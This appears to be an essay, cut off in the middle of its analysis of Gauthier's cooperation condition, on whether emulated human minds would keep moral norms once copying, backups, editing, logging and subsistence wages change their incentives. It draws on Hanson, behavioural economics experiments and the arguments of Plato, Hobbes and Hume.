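# Whether digital minds would keep pro-social norms when their incentives change

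## What a digital person is and which incentives would change

A digital person is a human mind, or one closely derived from a human mind, that runs as software. The usual proposal for making one is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and reproducing its functioning on a computer. The result is also called an upload or an "em", the economist Robin Hanson's abbreviation. An em would start with the memories and skills of the original person, and presumably their sense of right and wrong. It would live in conditions no human has lived in, because the em or its owner could copy it, store it, speed it up or switch it off. The question is whether an em would stay fair, honest and helpful when the rewards and penalties for its conduct differ from those for biological humans.

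*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would consult the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters for moral conduct when incentives change, because a model that has learned how someone behaves under familiar incentives may be quite wrong about how they would behave under unfamiliar ones.

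No digital person exists, and none is close. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, and that complete wiring maps exist only for small organisms such as the roundworm *C. elegans* (about 300 neurons) and the fruit fly (about 140,000). The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the contacts between neurons, is roughly a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced a complete fruit-fly brain running in a virtual body, but The Decoder noted in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the company had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", because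 a wiring map gives the number of connections but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse. Lifelike movement also proves little, as Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They attached a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between them, and got highly realistic fly walking, even though the combination is biologically meaningless. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates three to eight years for emulating a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly and "a few decades" for a human.

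### Norms and incentives

A pro-social attitude is a lasting willingness to give something up for the benefit of others. Someone who stops in the rain to help a stranger change a tyre, and would do it again next week, has one. A moral norm, such as waiting one's turn in a queue, is a shared rule about how one ought to act, which people follow partly for its own sake and partly because others expect it. A person has internalised a norm if she keeps to it even when nobody can see or punish a breach. A farm stall with an unattended cash box stays in business because enough of its customers have internalised the norm of paying. An incentive is any gain or loss attached to an act from outside, such as a parking fine, a tip, the neighbours' good opinion or, at the extreme, survival.

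In daily life, honesty and self-interest are hard to tell apart. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may be honest, or may want her customers back, and most likely both are true. In an ordinary town both motives lead her to do the same thing, so she never has to find out which one she is acting on, as she would if customers never came back.

### What differs for a digital person

The largest difference is that a digital person can be copied. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, describes reading out the state of one brain and writing it into new hardware while the original carries on. The two minds start out identical and drift apart as their experiences differ. Human systems of reward and punishment assume one body per person, so with copies it is unclear whom to punish. Hanson suggests that the law could hold every copy liable for what any one of them does, with fines where possible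 and insurance to spread the risk, and that lenders could turn away a whole lineage (all the copies descended from one scanned person) after one member deliberately defaults. Copying therefore changes the incentive that comes from personal accountability, and could weaken or strengthen it. A copy might misbehave and leave the rest of its lineage with the blame. Alternatively, a million copies, each liable for one member's theft, might monitor each other more closely than any human family does.

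Backups would give a digital person less reason to fear death. Someone with a saved brain state who dies in an accident loses only what happened since the last save, which Hanson suggests some uploads would mind about as much as forgetting a party because they were drunk. Threats of violence would be much less effective against such a person. But backups cost money, and whoever controls both the running copy and the files can delete the person permanently. Hanson also worries about pirates who steal a single copy and set millions of duplicates to work as slaves. On his account, then, digital people would still have reason to fear those with access to their files.

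The speed at which a digital mind runs changes how much it values future rewards. Humans behave well partly because they expect returned favours, a good reputation or repeat business later. Hanson considers a mind running about 260 times faster than a human brain. If such a person writes to a human and gets a reply the next day, she has waited 260 subjective days. Savings at 5 per cent a year would grow by about 0.02 per cent in one of her subjective years. But Hanson adds that market interest rates should rise if fast minds also make wealth grow faster, and that uploads would have reason to form communities that standardise on one speed. The incentive from future dealings might feel normal among neighbours running at the same rate, but it would be weak between a fast mind and a slow one, at least for the fast mind.

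Editing a digital person could change motives directly as well as incentives. Guilt comes from inside a person, so it is not an incentive as defined above, and an edit that removed it would change a motive. Editing also affects incentives by making a good reputation less valuable. A human who wants other people's trust has to behave well for years, and her record is useful evidence because nobody can quickly rewrite her temperament. If someone can rewrite a digital person's temperament, a good record is weaker evidence of future behavior, and the reward for building one shrinks. An employer with editing rights also has less need to pay or persuade. In 1994, Hanson expected only crude editing tools, the software equivalent of psychoactive drugs, but he saw that experimenters could try them repeatedly from an identical starting point, which no one can do with a human subject.

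Everything an em perceives and does passes through equipment that an operator can set to keep a log, though emulation does not produce one by itself. An investigator could also restart a saved copy of the em and question it. These records could change one human incentive, the risk of getting caught. For most people, that risk varies between near certainty and almost nothing over a day, but for an em it might be near certainty all the time. Hanson mentions two effects that would make wrongdoing harder to detect: ems may have conscious control of their faces and so reveal fewer lies, and someone who tortured an em would leave no physical evidence. The risk of getting caught would depend heavily on who runs the machines and who may read the logs.

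Finally, an em needs no food, nursing or upbringing. Humans depend on others for care in infancy, illness and old age, which gives them a lifelong reason to stay on good terms with family and neighbours. A copy arrives adult and trained, and does not grow frail as humans do, though Hanson allows that its mind might go mad or stop learning after some hundreds of subjective years. It would depend on a supplier of hardware, power and cooling rather than on people who know and care for it. If it runs out of money, its creditors can have it, in Hanson's word, "evicted" from its own brain.

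### Why wages might fall to the cost of running a mind

What digital persons would earn determines how much that last dependence matters. Hanson argues that each would earn very little. His argument is about copying, and he thinks it would hold even if hardly anyone wanted to be copied.

Hanson starts from a single upload, a contract lawyer who is indifferent to having more people like herself around. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start with nothing. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage would cover some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that minimum, nobody needs to pay for the copy up front, because it can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its earnings and still be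 glad to exist.

Each time an uploaded lawyer copies herself, the market gains a lawyer and the wage falls a little. She and her copies have the same reason to agree to another copy until the wage reaches the lowest income she would accept for one. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers earn 100 a day, that running a mind costs 10 a day including the loan, that most uploads would refuse to make a copy for less than 60, and that a handful would do it for 15. The handful keep copying after the others stop, and the wage ends up near 15. The lawyers who refused to go below 60 are out of work. Copies can also borrow to retrain, so wages in other trades fall too, but more slowly.

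At this stage the wage depends on somebody's preferences, and 15 is still above 10. In the second half of the argument, selection closes the gap. Selection changes a population's traits because some members multiply more than others, without anyone changing their mind. Uploads who accept less income leave more copies, and lenders look for them because they are the most likely to repay. Over many rounds of copying, the minimum acceptable income falls towards subsistence, the point at which any further cut to a worker's living standard would reduce her output so much that she could not afford even the lower standard. Subsistence can still include rest or company if they make a mind more productive over the long run, because they then count as running costs. Hanson expects only the "frills" to go.

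The argument requires copying to be cheap and fast, with no government able to effectively forbid or ration it. It also requires available credit and competitive hiring, with too many willing copiers for them to conspire to keep wages up. Competitive hiring is slightly at odds with Hanson's own prediction that copies of one lawyer would make up a large share of the profession, since a single lineage could agree to restrict its numbers, and he expects some families to try. But a lineage could not raise wages far, because once the wage exceeded the minimum that the next-cheapest family would accept, that family would start copying. The assumption that governments could not stop copying looks weaker. Hanson concedes that voters might demand a ban, and his reply, that some other country would go ahead or that copying would continue in secret, is a guess about politics.

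The essay also assumes, in its first pages, that human-level artificial intelligence is harder to build than uploads. Hanson accepts that his conclusions may no longer hold once machines designed from scratch can do the same work at a competitive price. If human emulation is a few decades away, as the Allen Institute says, such machines would have to cost more than copied humans until then and for some time after. That is a strong assumption, so the subsistence wage is best taken as a conditional result about what free copying does to pay while human labour is still in demand.

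Where the conditions do hold, they directly affect moral conduct, because a pro-social attitude is a willingness to give things up for others, and someone living at subsistence has nothing to spare. If she does too many unpaid favours, she misses a loan payment. Yet Hanson also remarks that a large family of standardised workers would have an advantage in building a reputation, so a family known for honest work might win enough business to make up for what its honesty costs.

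### Three questions in one

"Would digital persons stay moral?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is what values the copy starts with. That depends on the copy's fidelity, which would be properly tested by comparing an emulation with its original, especially in situations new to both. Nobody can run that test on a human, so the available evidence is indirect. It consists of what neuroscience can establish about which brain processes moral feeling depends on and whether emulations would include them. There is some reason to worry that they would not. Zanichelli and colleagues note that current models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond, and Hanson thought that early uploads with faulty hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad. Philosophical argument is also needed to settle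 what counts as having the same values.

How one digital person would respond to new incentives is a question about psychology, for which there is much better evidence. Experimenters can change what people earn, who watches them or how long a relationship will last, and measure whether they become more or less honest and generous. History offers slower examples, in which laws or markets changed around people who had grown up under the old ones. But every subject in these studies still has one body, one life and a reputation to protect when the study ends. Researchers also typically change only one or two incentives, while a digital person might lose half a dozen at once.

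A population's norms can also change because some members multiply faster than others. If ninety of a hundred digital persons are scrupulous and ten are not, and the ten double in number five times while the ninety stay as they are, the unscrupulous will number 320 out of 410, or 78 per cent, even though no individual has become less honest. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this kind of change. Studying it requires models of selection and cases in which one group with distinctive values outgrew its neighbours, such as Hanson's example of the Hutterites, an American religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century. The scrupulous could equally be the ones who multiply, so the result depends on who pays for copies and what sort of worker they want.

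## What a faithful copy carries over

The argument that a digital person would start out with human morals relies on how the brain produces them. Sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness are, whatever else they may be, tendencies to feel and act in certain ways in certain situations. A brain produces these tendencies by processing signals, so a copy that processes the same signals in the same way has the same tendencies. If a woman was kind on the day of her scan, her copy will be kind when it starts running.

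The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the sort of copy this argument needs, which he calls a functional isomorph. For each neuron, a computational element perfectly duplicates its input and output behaviour, and other elements do the same for any non-neural parts of the brain that make a difference. The elements connect to artificial eyes, ears and limbs, in a physical or virtual world. Signals pass through the copy as they would through the original brain, so it does what that brain would have done. Chalmers also imagines making the copy by replacing one neuron at a time. As long as each replacement behaves exactly like the part it replaces, its neighbours receive the same signals as before, and the person behaves at every stage as she would have without the operation. She could lose her conscience along the way only if a replacement behaved differently from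 the part it replaced.

Chalmers asks whether the copy would be conscious, and philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological believe it would not. But the copy could keep the original's character without being conscious. Chalmers points out that although a simulated rainstorm is not wet, a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts are organised. The tendency to return a lost wallet seems to depend only on organisation too. Nor does the copy have to be the same person as the original, since a molecule-for-molecule twin would be somebody else with the same conscience. The argument does make a substantial assumption, which Chalmers states openly, that the behaviour of the brain's parts is computable. If neurons do something that no computation can reproduce, no digital copy will be exact.

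In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Hanson where the desires of artificial minds would come from. Hanson answered that ems inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code" of evolution and keep them "even when those desires are no longer functional". Shame, for example, presumably helped people who could not survive without their neighbours, and an em who needs only electricity would still feel it. Hanson compares emulation to running an old program on a new computer by imitating the old machine, which an engineer can do without knowing how the program works. Engineers could therefore copy guilt without understanding it, but then they could not inspect the copy to confirm that guilt is there.

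All this applies only to copies of brains. Kocarev and Koteska (2020), in *Digital me ontology and ethics*, think an artificial agent built from data about someone's personality could develop an ethics very different from that of humans. It would have no inherited brain mechanisms to prevent this.

### The same disposition in a new situation

A disposition links situations to acts. A man who always gives up his seat to the elderly will stay seated on a bus full of students, though his manners haven't changed. The continuity argument therefore supports the conclusion that the em will do what the original would have done in the same situation. It doesn't establish what either of them would do in a situation that neither has met.

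In 2013 the economists Krupka and Weber showed, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, that a small change in a situation can change how people divide money. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. In the standard version the dictator received an envelope with ten $1 bills and the partner's envelope was empty. In the "bully" version both envelopes held $5, and the dictator could give up to $5 or take up to $5. The dictators chose alone in a hallway, and the same final divisions were possible in both versions. The only difference was that a dictator who wanted more than half in the bully version had to take money from the partner's envelope. Leaving aside the few who gave away more than half, 17 per cent of dictators split the money evenly in the standard version and 37 per cent in the bully version.

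Krupka and Weber had asked 199 other people to rate how socially appropriate each choice was, and paid them for matching the most common rating so that they would report the shared view and not their own. On a scale from −1 to 1, an $8–$2 split in the dictator's favor was rated −0.44 if he had given $2 and −0.67 if he had taken $3. Krupka and Weber then estimated how much weight dictators put on money and on appropriateness. The weight on appropriateness did not differ detectably between the versions. On average, dictators would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

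They got nearly the same figure, $5.68, from an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber. Some dictators in that study could leave with the whole $10 before the game began, and their partner would never learn about it. Average sharing fell by about half. The raters had judged leaving to be much less inappropriate than playing and keeping everything (−0.07 against −0.80), which would explain why people who cared just as much about norms shared so much less.

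These results are good evidence that conduct can change a lot while values stay the same, but they have two weaknesses. Different people played each version, so the weight was stable across groups, but nobody tested whether it is stable in one person across situations. And a third set of data, from an experiment by John List, gave a figure of only $2.67, with a wide margin of error.

### A model of keeping a promise

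The economics of norms and social image suggests a simple way to separate a person's values from her circumstances. Suppose she has made a promise that has become inconvenient. She keeps it if

care for the other + norm commitment + (visibility × esteem) + (detection chance × penalty) ≥ temptation.

Care for the other is the weight she gives to what the other party would lose. Norm commitment is the weight she gives to keeping promises for its own sake. Krupka and Weber represent it as a concern for what society thinks appropriate. Capraro and Perc, in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021), instead use the person's own judgement of what is right, which fits an internalised norm better. The visibility term comes from Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), a theoretical paper that divides the motives for good deeds into intrinsic, extrinsic and reputational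 ones. Bénabou and Tirole multiply the reputational motive by the deed's visibility, which covers the probability that somebody sees it, how many people hear of it and how long the record lasts. The last term on the left is ordinary deterrence.

In an invented example, care is worth 2 to her, norm commitment 4, full public esteem 6 and avoiding the penalty 10. Half the people who matter to her will hear what she does, and the chance of detection and punishment is 0.3. Her motivation to keep the promise totals 2 + 4 + (0.5 × 6) + (0.3 × 10) = 12. The temptation to break it is 9, so she keeps it.

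Suppose her em lives where nobody will hear of a broken promise and nobody can trace one. Visibility and detection are both zero, the total is 6, and she breaks the promise. The numbers that describe her are the same as before the scan. She cares as much about the other party and about promises, and she would still enjoy being well thought of if anyone were there to do so. If instead everybody hears of what she does but nobody can punish her, the total is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 again, and she keeps her word, so greater visibility can make up for the loss of punishment.

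A second woman is identical except that her norm commitment is 7. In the old conditions both women keep their promises, so their friends would have trouble telling them apart. With no audience and no penalty, the second woman's total is 9, which is just enough for her to go on keeping her promises. An accurate scan would preserve the difference in their commitment but wouldn't reveal it to anyone.

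Temptation also depends on circumstances. An em on Hanson's subsistence wage might need the money from one broken promise to pay for her hardware. If that raises the temptation from 9 to 13, she breaks the promise even though the audience and penalties haven't changed.

The reverse can also happen. If her norm commitment falls from 4 to 2 over the years, her total in the old conditions is 10, which still exceeds 9, so her conduct stays the same even though her values have changed. An em's conduct is therefore a poor test of whether she has become a worse person, and restoring her former circumstances to see whether she behaves again is not much better. A tester would also have to increase the temptation. At a temptation of 11, she would keep the promise only if her values were undiminished, giving her a total of 12 rather than 10.

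Predictions about ems often fail to separate changes in values from changes in conduct. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* assumes that ems function like human brains and collects reasons, many of them from Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, why their values might still differ from ours. Some of these reasons concern conduct. Ems on low pay would have less money for altruistic causes, however altruistic they were. Others concern values. Ems have no reason to farm animals or test drugs on them, and Oesterheld suggests that they would come to care more about animals, since people tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they do. A third case could be a change in conduct or in values. Ems need not fear that the destruction of nature will kill them, so they may do less to protect it. But if fear was the main reason humans protected nature, they never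 valued it for its own sake, and no value has been lost. Oesterheld thinks that such arguments should move probabilities by "single percentage points at most".

The model crudely treats esteem as a fixed sum. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, esteem depends on what observers infer about a person's motives, so paying people for a good deed can lower the esteem they get for it. This is one way an outside reward can weaken a moral motive, an effect called crowding out.

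Bénabou and Tirole's theory also complicates the idea that norm commitment is wholly internal. They suggest that people remember what they did but forget what they felt when they decided to do it, so they later judge their own character by their actions. This gives them a reason to behave well even when alone. They cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which people could choose not to find out how their decision would affect somebody else. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know and then acted selfishly, which looks more like protecting a self-image than concern for the other person. If some of the 4 points of norm commitment come from this motive, they depend on how memory works. An em who could call up a saved state and see exactly what her motives had been would not need her actions as evidence, so the theory implies that she would have one less reason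 to behave well. This is speculative, but it suggests that a motive that works even in private may not survive some other changes in a digital person's circumstances.

### Care for others and personal norms

When there is no audience or penalty, the only reasons left to follow a pro-social norm are care for the other person and commitment to the norm itself. Economists approximate this condition by having strangers play a game once, anonymously, for money. Many players still give up some of the money. Capraro and Perc review these experiments and conclude that caring about other people's payoffs, once the usual explanation, cannot be the whole reason, because people treat identical payoffs differently depending on how they come about.

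In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of the money, and the other can accept it or refuse and leave both with nothing. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that people accepted an offer of 2 out of 10 more readily when the proposer's only alternative had been to offer nothing than when it had been an even split. Somebody who cared only about payoffs, whether her own or the proposer's, would have treated the two offers alike. Concern for payoffs doesn't fully explain honesty either. In some experiments where a lie would benefit the liar and the listener equally, a significant proportion of players told the truth, although players who cared only about payoffs would all have lied.

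Capraro and Perc think that personal norms, meaning a person's own standards of right and wrong in a given situation, better explain such results. They also think these norms explain private conduct better than beliefs about what others approve of. When Schram and Charness had third parties advise players in a dictator game on what others would consider proper, the players gave more only if their choices were public. Asking people beforehand what they thought was morally right increased private giving, and the effect lasted into a second game with a different structure. Outside the laboratory, the same question raised online donations to charity by 44 per cent. When Capraro and Rand made people's own view of what was right conflict with what most others were doing, people tended to follow their own view.

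This is fairly encouraging for a digital person who no longer has anyone watching her, since a faithful copy of her brain would keep her personal norms. But Capraro and Perc don't estimate how much people care about payoffs relative to personal norms, and the 2 and the 4 in the model are not measurements. They grant that payoffs still matter and that personal norms may develop from social ones. Their evidence is weakest on truth-telling, the behavior closest to keeping promises. They know of no study that directly tests whether personal norms lie behind it, and they infer that they do from the finding that people who tell the truth in one game tend to give and cooperate in others.

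In a newer review, *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort. Their disagreement with Capraro and Perc is partly about labels, because they also cover reciprocity, the wish to avoid guilt and concern for one's self-image, some of which Capraro and Perc would probably call personal norms. On either account, faithful copies of most people would keep some unselfish motives.

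The balance between the two motives matters more when the situation is unfamiliar. Someone who cares about another's payoff needs to know only who gains and who loses. Whether a norm applies to an act depends on how the act is described, and the same act can be described in different ways. In an ultimatum experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, some players could choose "rejecting the proposer's offer" and others could choose "reducing the proposer's payoff". The two options had identical effects, yet players judged "reducing" to be morally worse and were less willing to do it.

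Digital minds would often do things that have no settled description. If an em copies herself at noon to finish some paperwork and deletes the copy at six, she might regard the deletion as killing someone or as forgetting an afternoon. If she made a promise before she was copied, she and the copy both remember making it, and it is unclear whether both have to keep it. Even if the scan perfectly preserved her commitment to the norms against killing and breaking promises, she could not tell from that commitment alone whether she was about to violate one.

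### Copies that leave something out

The continuity argument assumes an exact copy, but nobody knows how exact a copy has to be to preserve character. Zanichelli and colleagues touch only briefly on neuroplasticity, the process by which a brain changes with experience, and largely set aside which genes are active in a cell and which proteins it contains. They do not address whether an emulation would preserve personality, a reasonable limit for a technical survey.

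Partial copies are a particular worry. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of reasoning and language, may be the easiest part to get running because its structure is fairly uniform. Its functions are also easier to check, since an engineer can see whether an emulation solves a problem but would find it much harder to tell whether it gets angry at the right moments. The deeper systems that drive attachment, distress and anger are more varied, and a team under pressure to produce a working mind might settle for a rough approximation of them. The resulting em could remember her promises and explain why people ought to keep them without feeling much urge to do so.

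In the model, that is a change of values, and it happens at the scan, before any incentive changes. If care falls from 2 to 0 and norm commitment from 4 to 1, her total in the old conditions is 7, and she breaks a promise that the original would have kept. Esteem might lose some of its force too. Bénabou and Tirole allow for two reasons to want a good reputation, its practical advantages and the pleasure of being well regarded, and a copy that cannot feel ashamed would have only the practical one. The same deep systems presumably also produce spite and rage, so a copy without them might be colder but less cruel. An employer who tested only her work might not notice either loss. Chalmers expects that friends and family who see partly uploaded people behaving normally will accept them as conscious. Normal behaviour among friends would be much weaker evidence that a conscience was intact, because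 that is where people with a weak conscience get the most help behaving well.

The missing part might also lie outside the brain. Hormones from elsewhere in the body affect mood and attachment, and a racing heart is part of fear. Some critics of uploading conclude that love and care require a living body, so no copy of a brain could have them.

People paralysed from the neck down still love their families, so caring for others does not depend on moving or feeling one's limbs. If an exact emulation replaced such a person's brain and received similar inputs, it is hard to see why the love would stop. The example shows less about hormones, because a paralysed person's bloodstream still carries them to the brain. Chalmers's definition covers hormones, but only in principle. A functional isomorph has to reproduce any chemical signal that affects how the brain works, so an emulation that omits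 one is not the copy the argument was about.

Critics also object that even a perfect copy would change if its surroundings did. They argue that an identical brain given a steady supply of cocaine would soon have different values. This doesn't show that values come from somewhere other than the brain, since cocaine works by altering the brain. But it does show how much the reply depends on the words "similar inputs". An exact emulation with matching inputs would love and care as the original did. A digital person would get matching inputs, including a heartbeat and the touch of a hand, only if somebody supplied them, and in an economy like the one Hanson describes, each input would have to be worth the computing time it used.

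## Whether a person has reason to keep norms that no longer pay

An em who knows that nobody can trace a broken promise to her may still feel that she ought to keep her word, and if she is reflective, she may ask whether she should listen to that feeling. Philosophers have argued about this question for more than two thousand years with humans in mind, usually by imagining someone who escapes one of the normal penalties for wrongdoing. Their arguments are relevant to what digital persons would do, because people sometimes act on such conclusions. A digital person who decided that her conscience was a useless leftover might also be able to have it removed.

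### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents the sceptical case, which he doesn't believe but wants to hear Socrates refute. He says that people would most like to wrong others and escape punishment, and would least like to suffer wrongs without being able to retaliate. Since few can do the first or avoid the second, they agree not to wrong each other, and they call the agreement justice. Glaucon says that nobody strong enough to ignore such an agreement would accept it. To support this, he tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who found a gold ring that could make him invisible and used it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, Glaucon says, they would end up doing the same things.

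Glaucon predicts that everyone who had the ring would use it to act unjustly, which is probably false. In anonymous experiments, many people who could keep all the money leave some of it for a stranger, though the stakes are only a few dollars, far less than the ring's owner could gain. Experiments cannot settle Glaucon's further claim that a man who used the ring this way would be right to, and that people would privately think anyone who refused "a most wretched idiot".

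Glaucon then makes the test harder. The just man must live his whole life with a reputation for injustice, while the unjust man hides his injustice so well that everybody admires him. Otherwise one couldn't tell whether the just man cared about justice or about its rewards. A digital person could be in the just man's position if somebody forged her logs, or if outsiders blamed her for what another copy of her had done.

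Socrates replies in Book IV of the *Republic* that justice is primarily a condition of the soul. The soul has three parts: reason, appetite, and spirit, which gets angry and cares about honour. In a just person each part does its own work and reason rules. Justice is to the soul as health is to the body, so a person who acts unjustly harms herself, whether or not anyone finds out.

That reply doesn't rely on the risk of being caught, so it ought to apply to an em as well as to a shepherd, but it has weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* points out that Plato needs to show that people with well-ordered souls will do what justice ordinarily requires, such as paying their debts, and that Socrates doesn't address this at the end of Book IV. Socrates later compares the philosopher with the tyrant, whose limitless appetites leave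 him always frustrated, regretful and afraid. That is a poor match for Glaucon's request to compare the unluckiest just person with the luckiest unjust one. The entry also observes that someone who consistently pursues money or honour might, in favourable circumstances, escape regret and fear altogether.

Digital life could make it much easier to cheat and still be happy. An em who could limit her appetites to what she could satisfy, and delete her regrets, might cheat and be perfectly content. Plato has further arguments, about pleasure, and he would presumably call her sick even without symptoms. But readers were persuaded that the tyrant was sick largely because he was miserable, and she would not share his misery.

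### The Foole and the sensible knave

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant, or binding agreement, whenever one gains by it. The Foole has in mind gains as large as a kingdom, which would put the winner beyond other people's power. Hobbes too derives the rules of justice from self-preservation, so he cannot simply reply that treachery is wicked. The article *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* calls the line between the two positions "very fine indeed".

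Hobbes confines his reply to agreements that the other party has already carried out or that some power can enforce. He argues first that whether a decision is reasonable depends on what the person could foresee, so a lucky outcome doesn't justify a reckless choice. Second, he argues that nobody can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his covenants shows that he thinks such breaches reasonable, and no society will admit or keep him except by mistake. He cannot foresee other people's mistakes, so it is unreasonable to rely on them for his safety, even if he gets away with it.

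The reply depends on several facts about human life. The man needs allies to survive, he cannot predict what others will notice, and his breach exposes him. An em with her own power supply and backups in several countries would need allies much less. If she could examine other people's minds, she might predict their mistakes well enough to rely on those mistakes. A copy that will soon be deleted has no future place in society to lose.

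On the other hand, most ems in Hanson's economy would depend on somebody else's hardware, and losing her supplier would kill an em at least as surely as exile killed a man in Hobbes's time. If everything she did were logged, she could not hide breaking a norm either. If her lineage shared the blame, even a short-lived copy would put others at risk, though this would restrain her only if she cared about them. Hobbes's argument is therefore stronger for poor, closely watched ems and fails for powerful, self-sufficient ones. This result is uncomfortable, but Hume might have accepted it, since he thought strict justice would not bind us towards creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment.

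In the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume describes a knave who is less ambitious than the Foole and harder to answer. The knave agrees that honesty is generally the best policy and that society could not survive without respect for property. But he "takes advantage of all the exceptions", acting dishonestly when a single act will enrich him without noticeably damaging the system he profits from.

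Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that satisfies him. His reply is addressed to people who already recoil from treachery. They value peace of mind, awareness of their own integrity and the ability to look back on their conduct with satisfaction. They also see knaves who meant to cheat only in moderation give in to temptation and lose everyone's trust. Hume argues that even a knave who is never caught has given up a good character, at least in his own eyes, for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when the best pleasures, such as conversation and study, cost nothing.

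Some of Hume's argument would not apply to digital minds. The knave who goes too far is caught because his self-control is weak and other people are watching, but an em might be able to set a limit on her own cheating that she could not exceed. Hume's remark about toys also assumes that necessities take little to supply: "How little is requisite to supply the necessities of nature?" An em on a subsistence wage needs everything she earns to supply them. If she cheats, she buys running time, and she could reasonably say that she needs it to stay alive.

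A faithful copy would inherit the feelings that peace of mind depends on, so peace of mind looks like a safer reason to keep norms, but Hume gives a reason to think that these feelings need maintenance. Earlier in the same chapter, he says that pursuing a good name makes us review our conduct as others would see it, and that we need other people's approval to support our own "tottering judgment". An em whose reputation no longer mattered would lose that support. She might keep reviewing her conduct but gradually hold it to a lower standard.

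Hume considers a primitive version of editing, in which a man with "full power of modelling his own disposition" has to choose which desire to build his happiness on. Hume recommends benevolence because it is pleasant to feel and to remember, and because it wins other people's goodwill, whereas they resent success in the pursuit of wealth or power. The first two advantages don't depend on anyone else, so an em with real power over her own desires would still have a selfish reason to stay kind. But the knave's exceptions are breaches of justice, the one virtue that Hume concedes might seem to leave a person worse off. So an em could take Hume's advice and be sincerely generous to her friends, but still defraud an insurance company.

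### When a cooperative disposition pays

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to answer the Foole without appealing to his feelings. Gauthier argues that a purely self-interested person has reason to become someone who keeps agreements even when cheating would pay. McClennen (1988) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that this claim is logically independent of Gauthier's views about which agreements are fair.

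In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Gauthier compares two kinds of player who meet only once, so neither has to fear retaliation. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most at the time, so she cheats. A constrained maximiser cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate in return, and does so even though she could gain by cheating them.

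Suppose that successful cheating is worth 1 and that its victim gets 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ to each player and no cooperation is worth u′, with 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. Players can judge one another's dispositions only imperfectly, so three probabilities matter:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will mistake her for a cooperator, while the straightforward one recognises her and cheats.
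- r is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the population is a constrained maximiser.

A constrained maximiser starts from u′, the value of no cooperation. With probability rp she meets and recognises another of her kind, which gains her u″ − u′. With probability (1 − r)q she meets a cheat and trusts her, which costs her u′. On average she gets

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from u′. With probability rq she meets a constrained maximiser and successfully cheats her, gaining 1 − u′. Her average is

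u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The constrained maximiser does better when her average is larger. Subtracting u′ from both sides and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first fraction compares what a successful cheat gains with what a cooperator gains. The second fraction reflects the losses from trusting cheats, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. If u″ = 2/3, u′ = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the fractions are 2 and 1, so the threshold is 3, which means two cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as a cheat is to fool one of them.

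The table uses the same payoffs and population, with invented values of p and q, to show what happens when minds become easier or harder to read.

| Situation | p | q | p/q | Constrained maximiser's average | Straightforward maximiser's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge one another fairly well | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| People can inspect one another's minds | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
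| Cheats can fake a cooperative disposition | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Being able to inspect minds lowers q, and with these payoffs constrained maximisers then do better than cheats even if they are only 6 per cent of the population. But q rises if cheats can pass as constrained maximisers. At p/q = 2, a constrained maximiser does worse than a cheat in any mixed population. If cheats pass so well that p equals q, she does worse whatever the payoffs, because u″ is less than 1, which makes the first fraction alone greater than 1.

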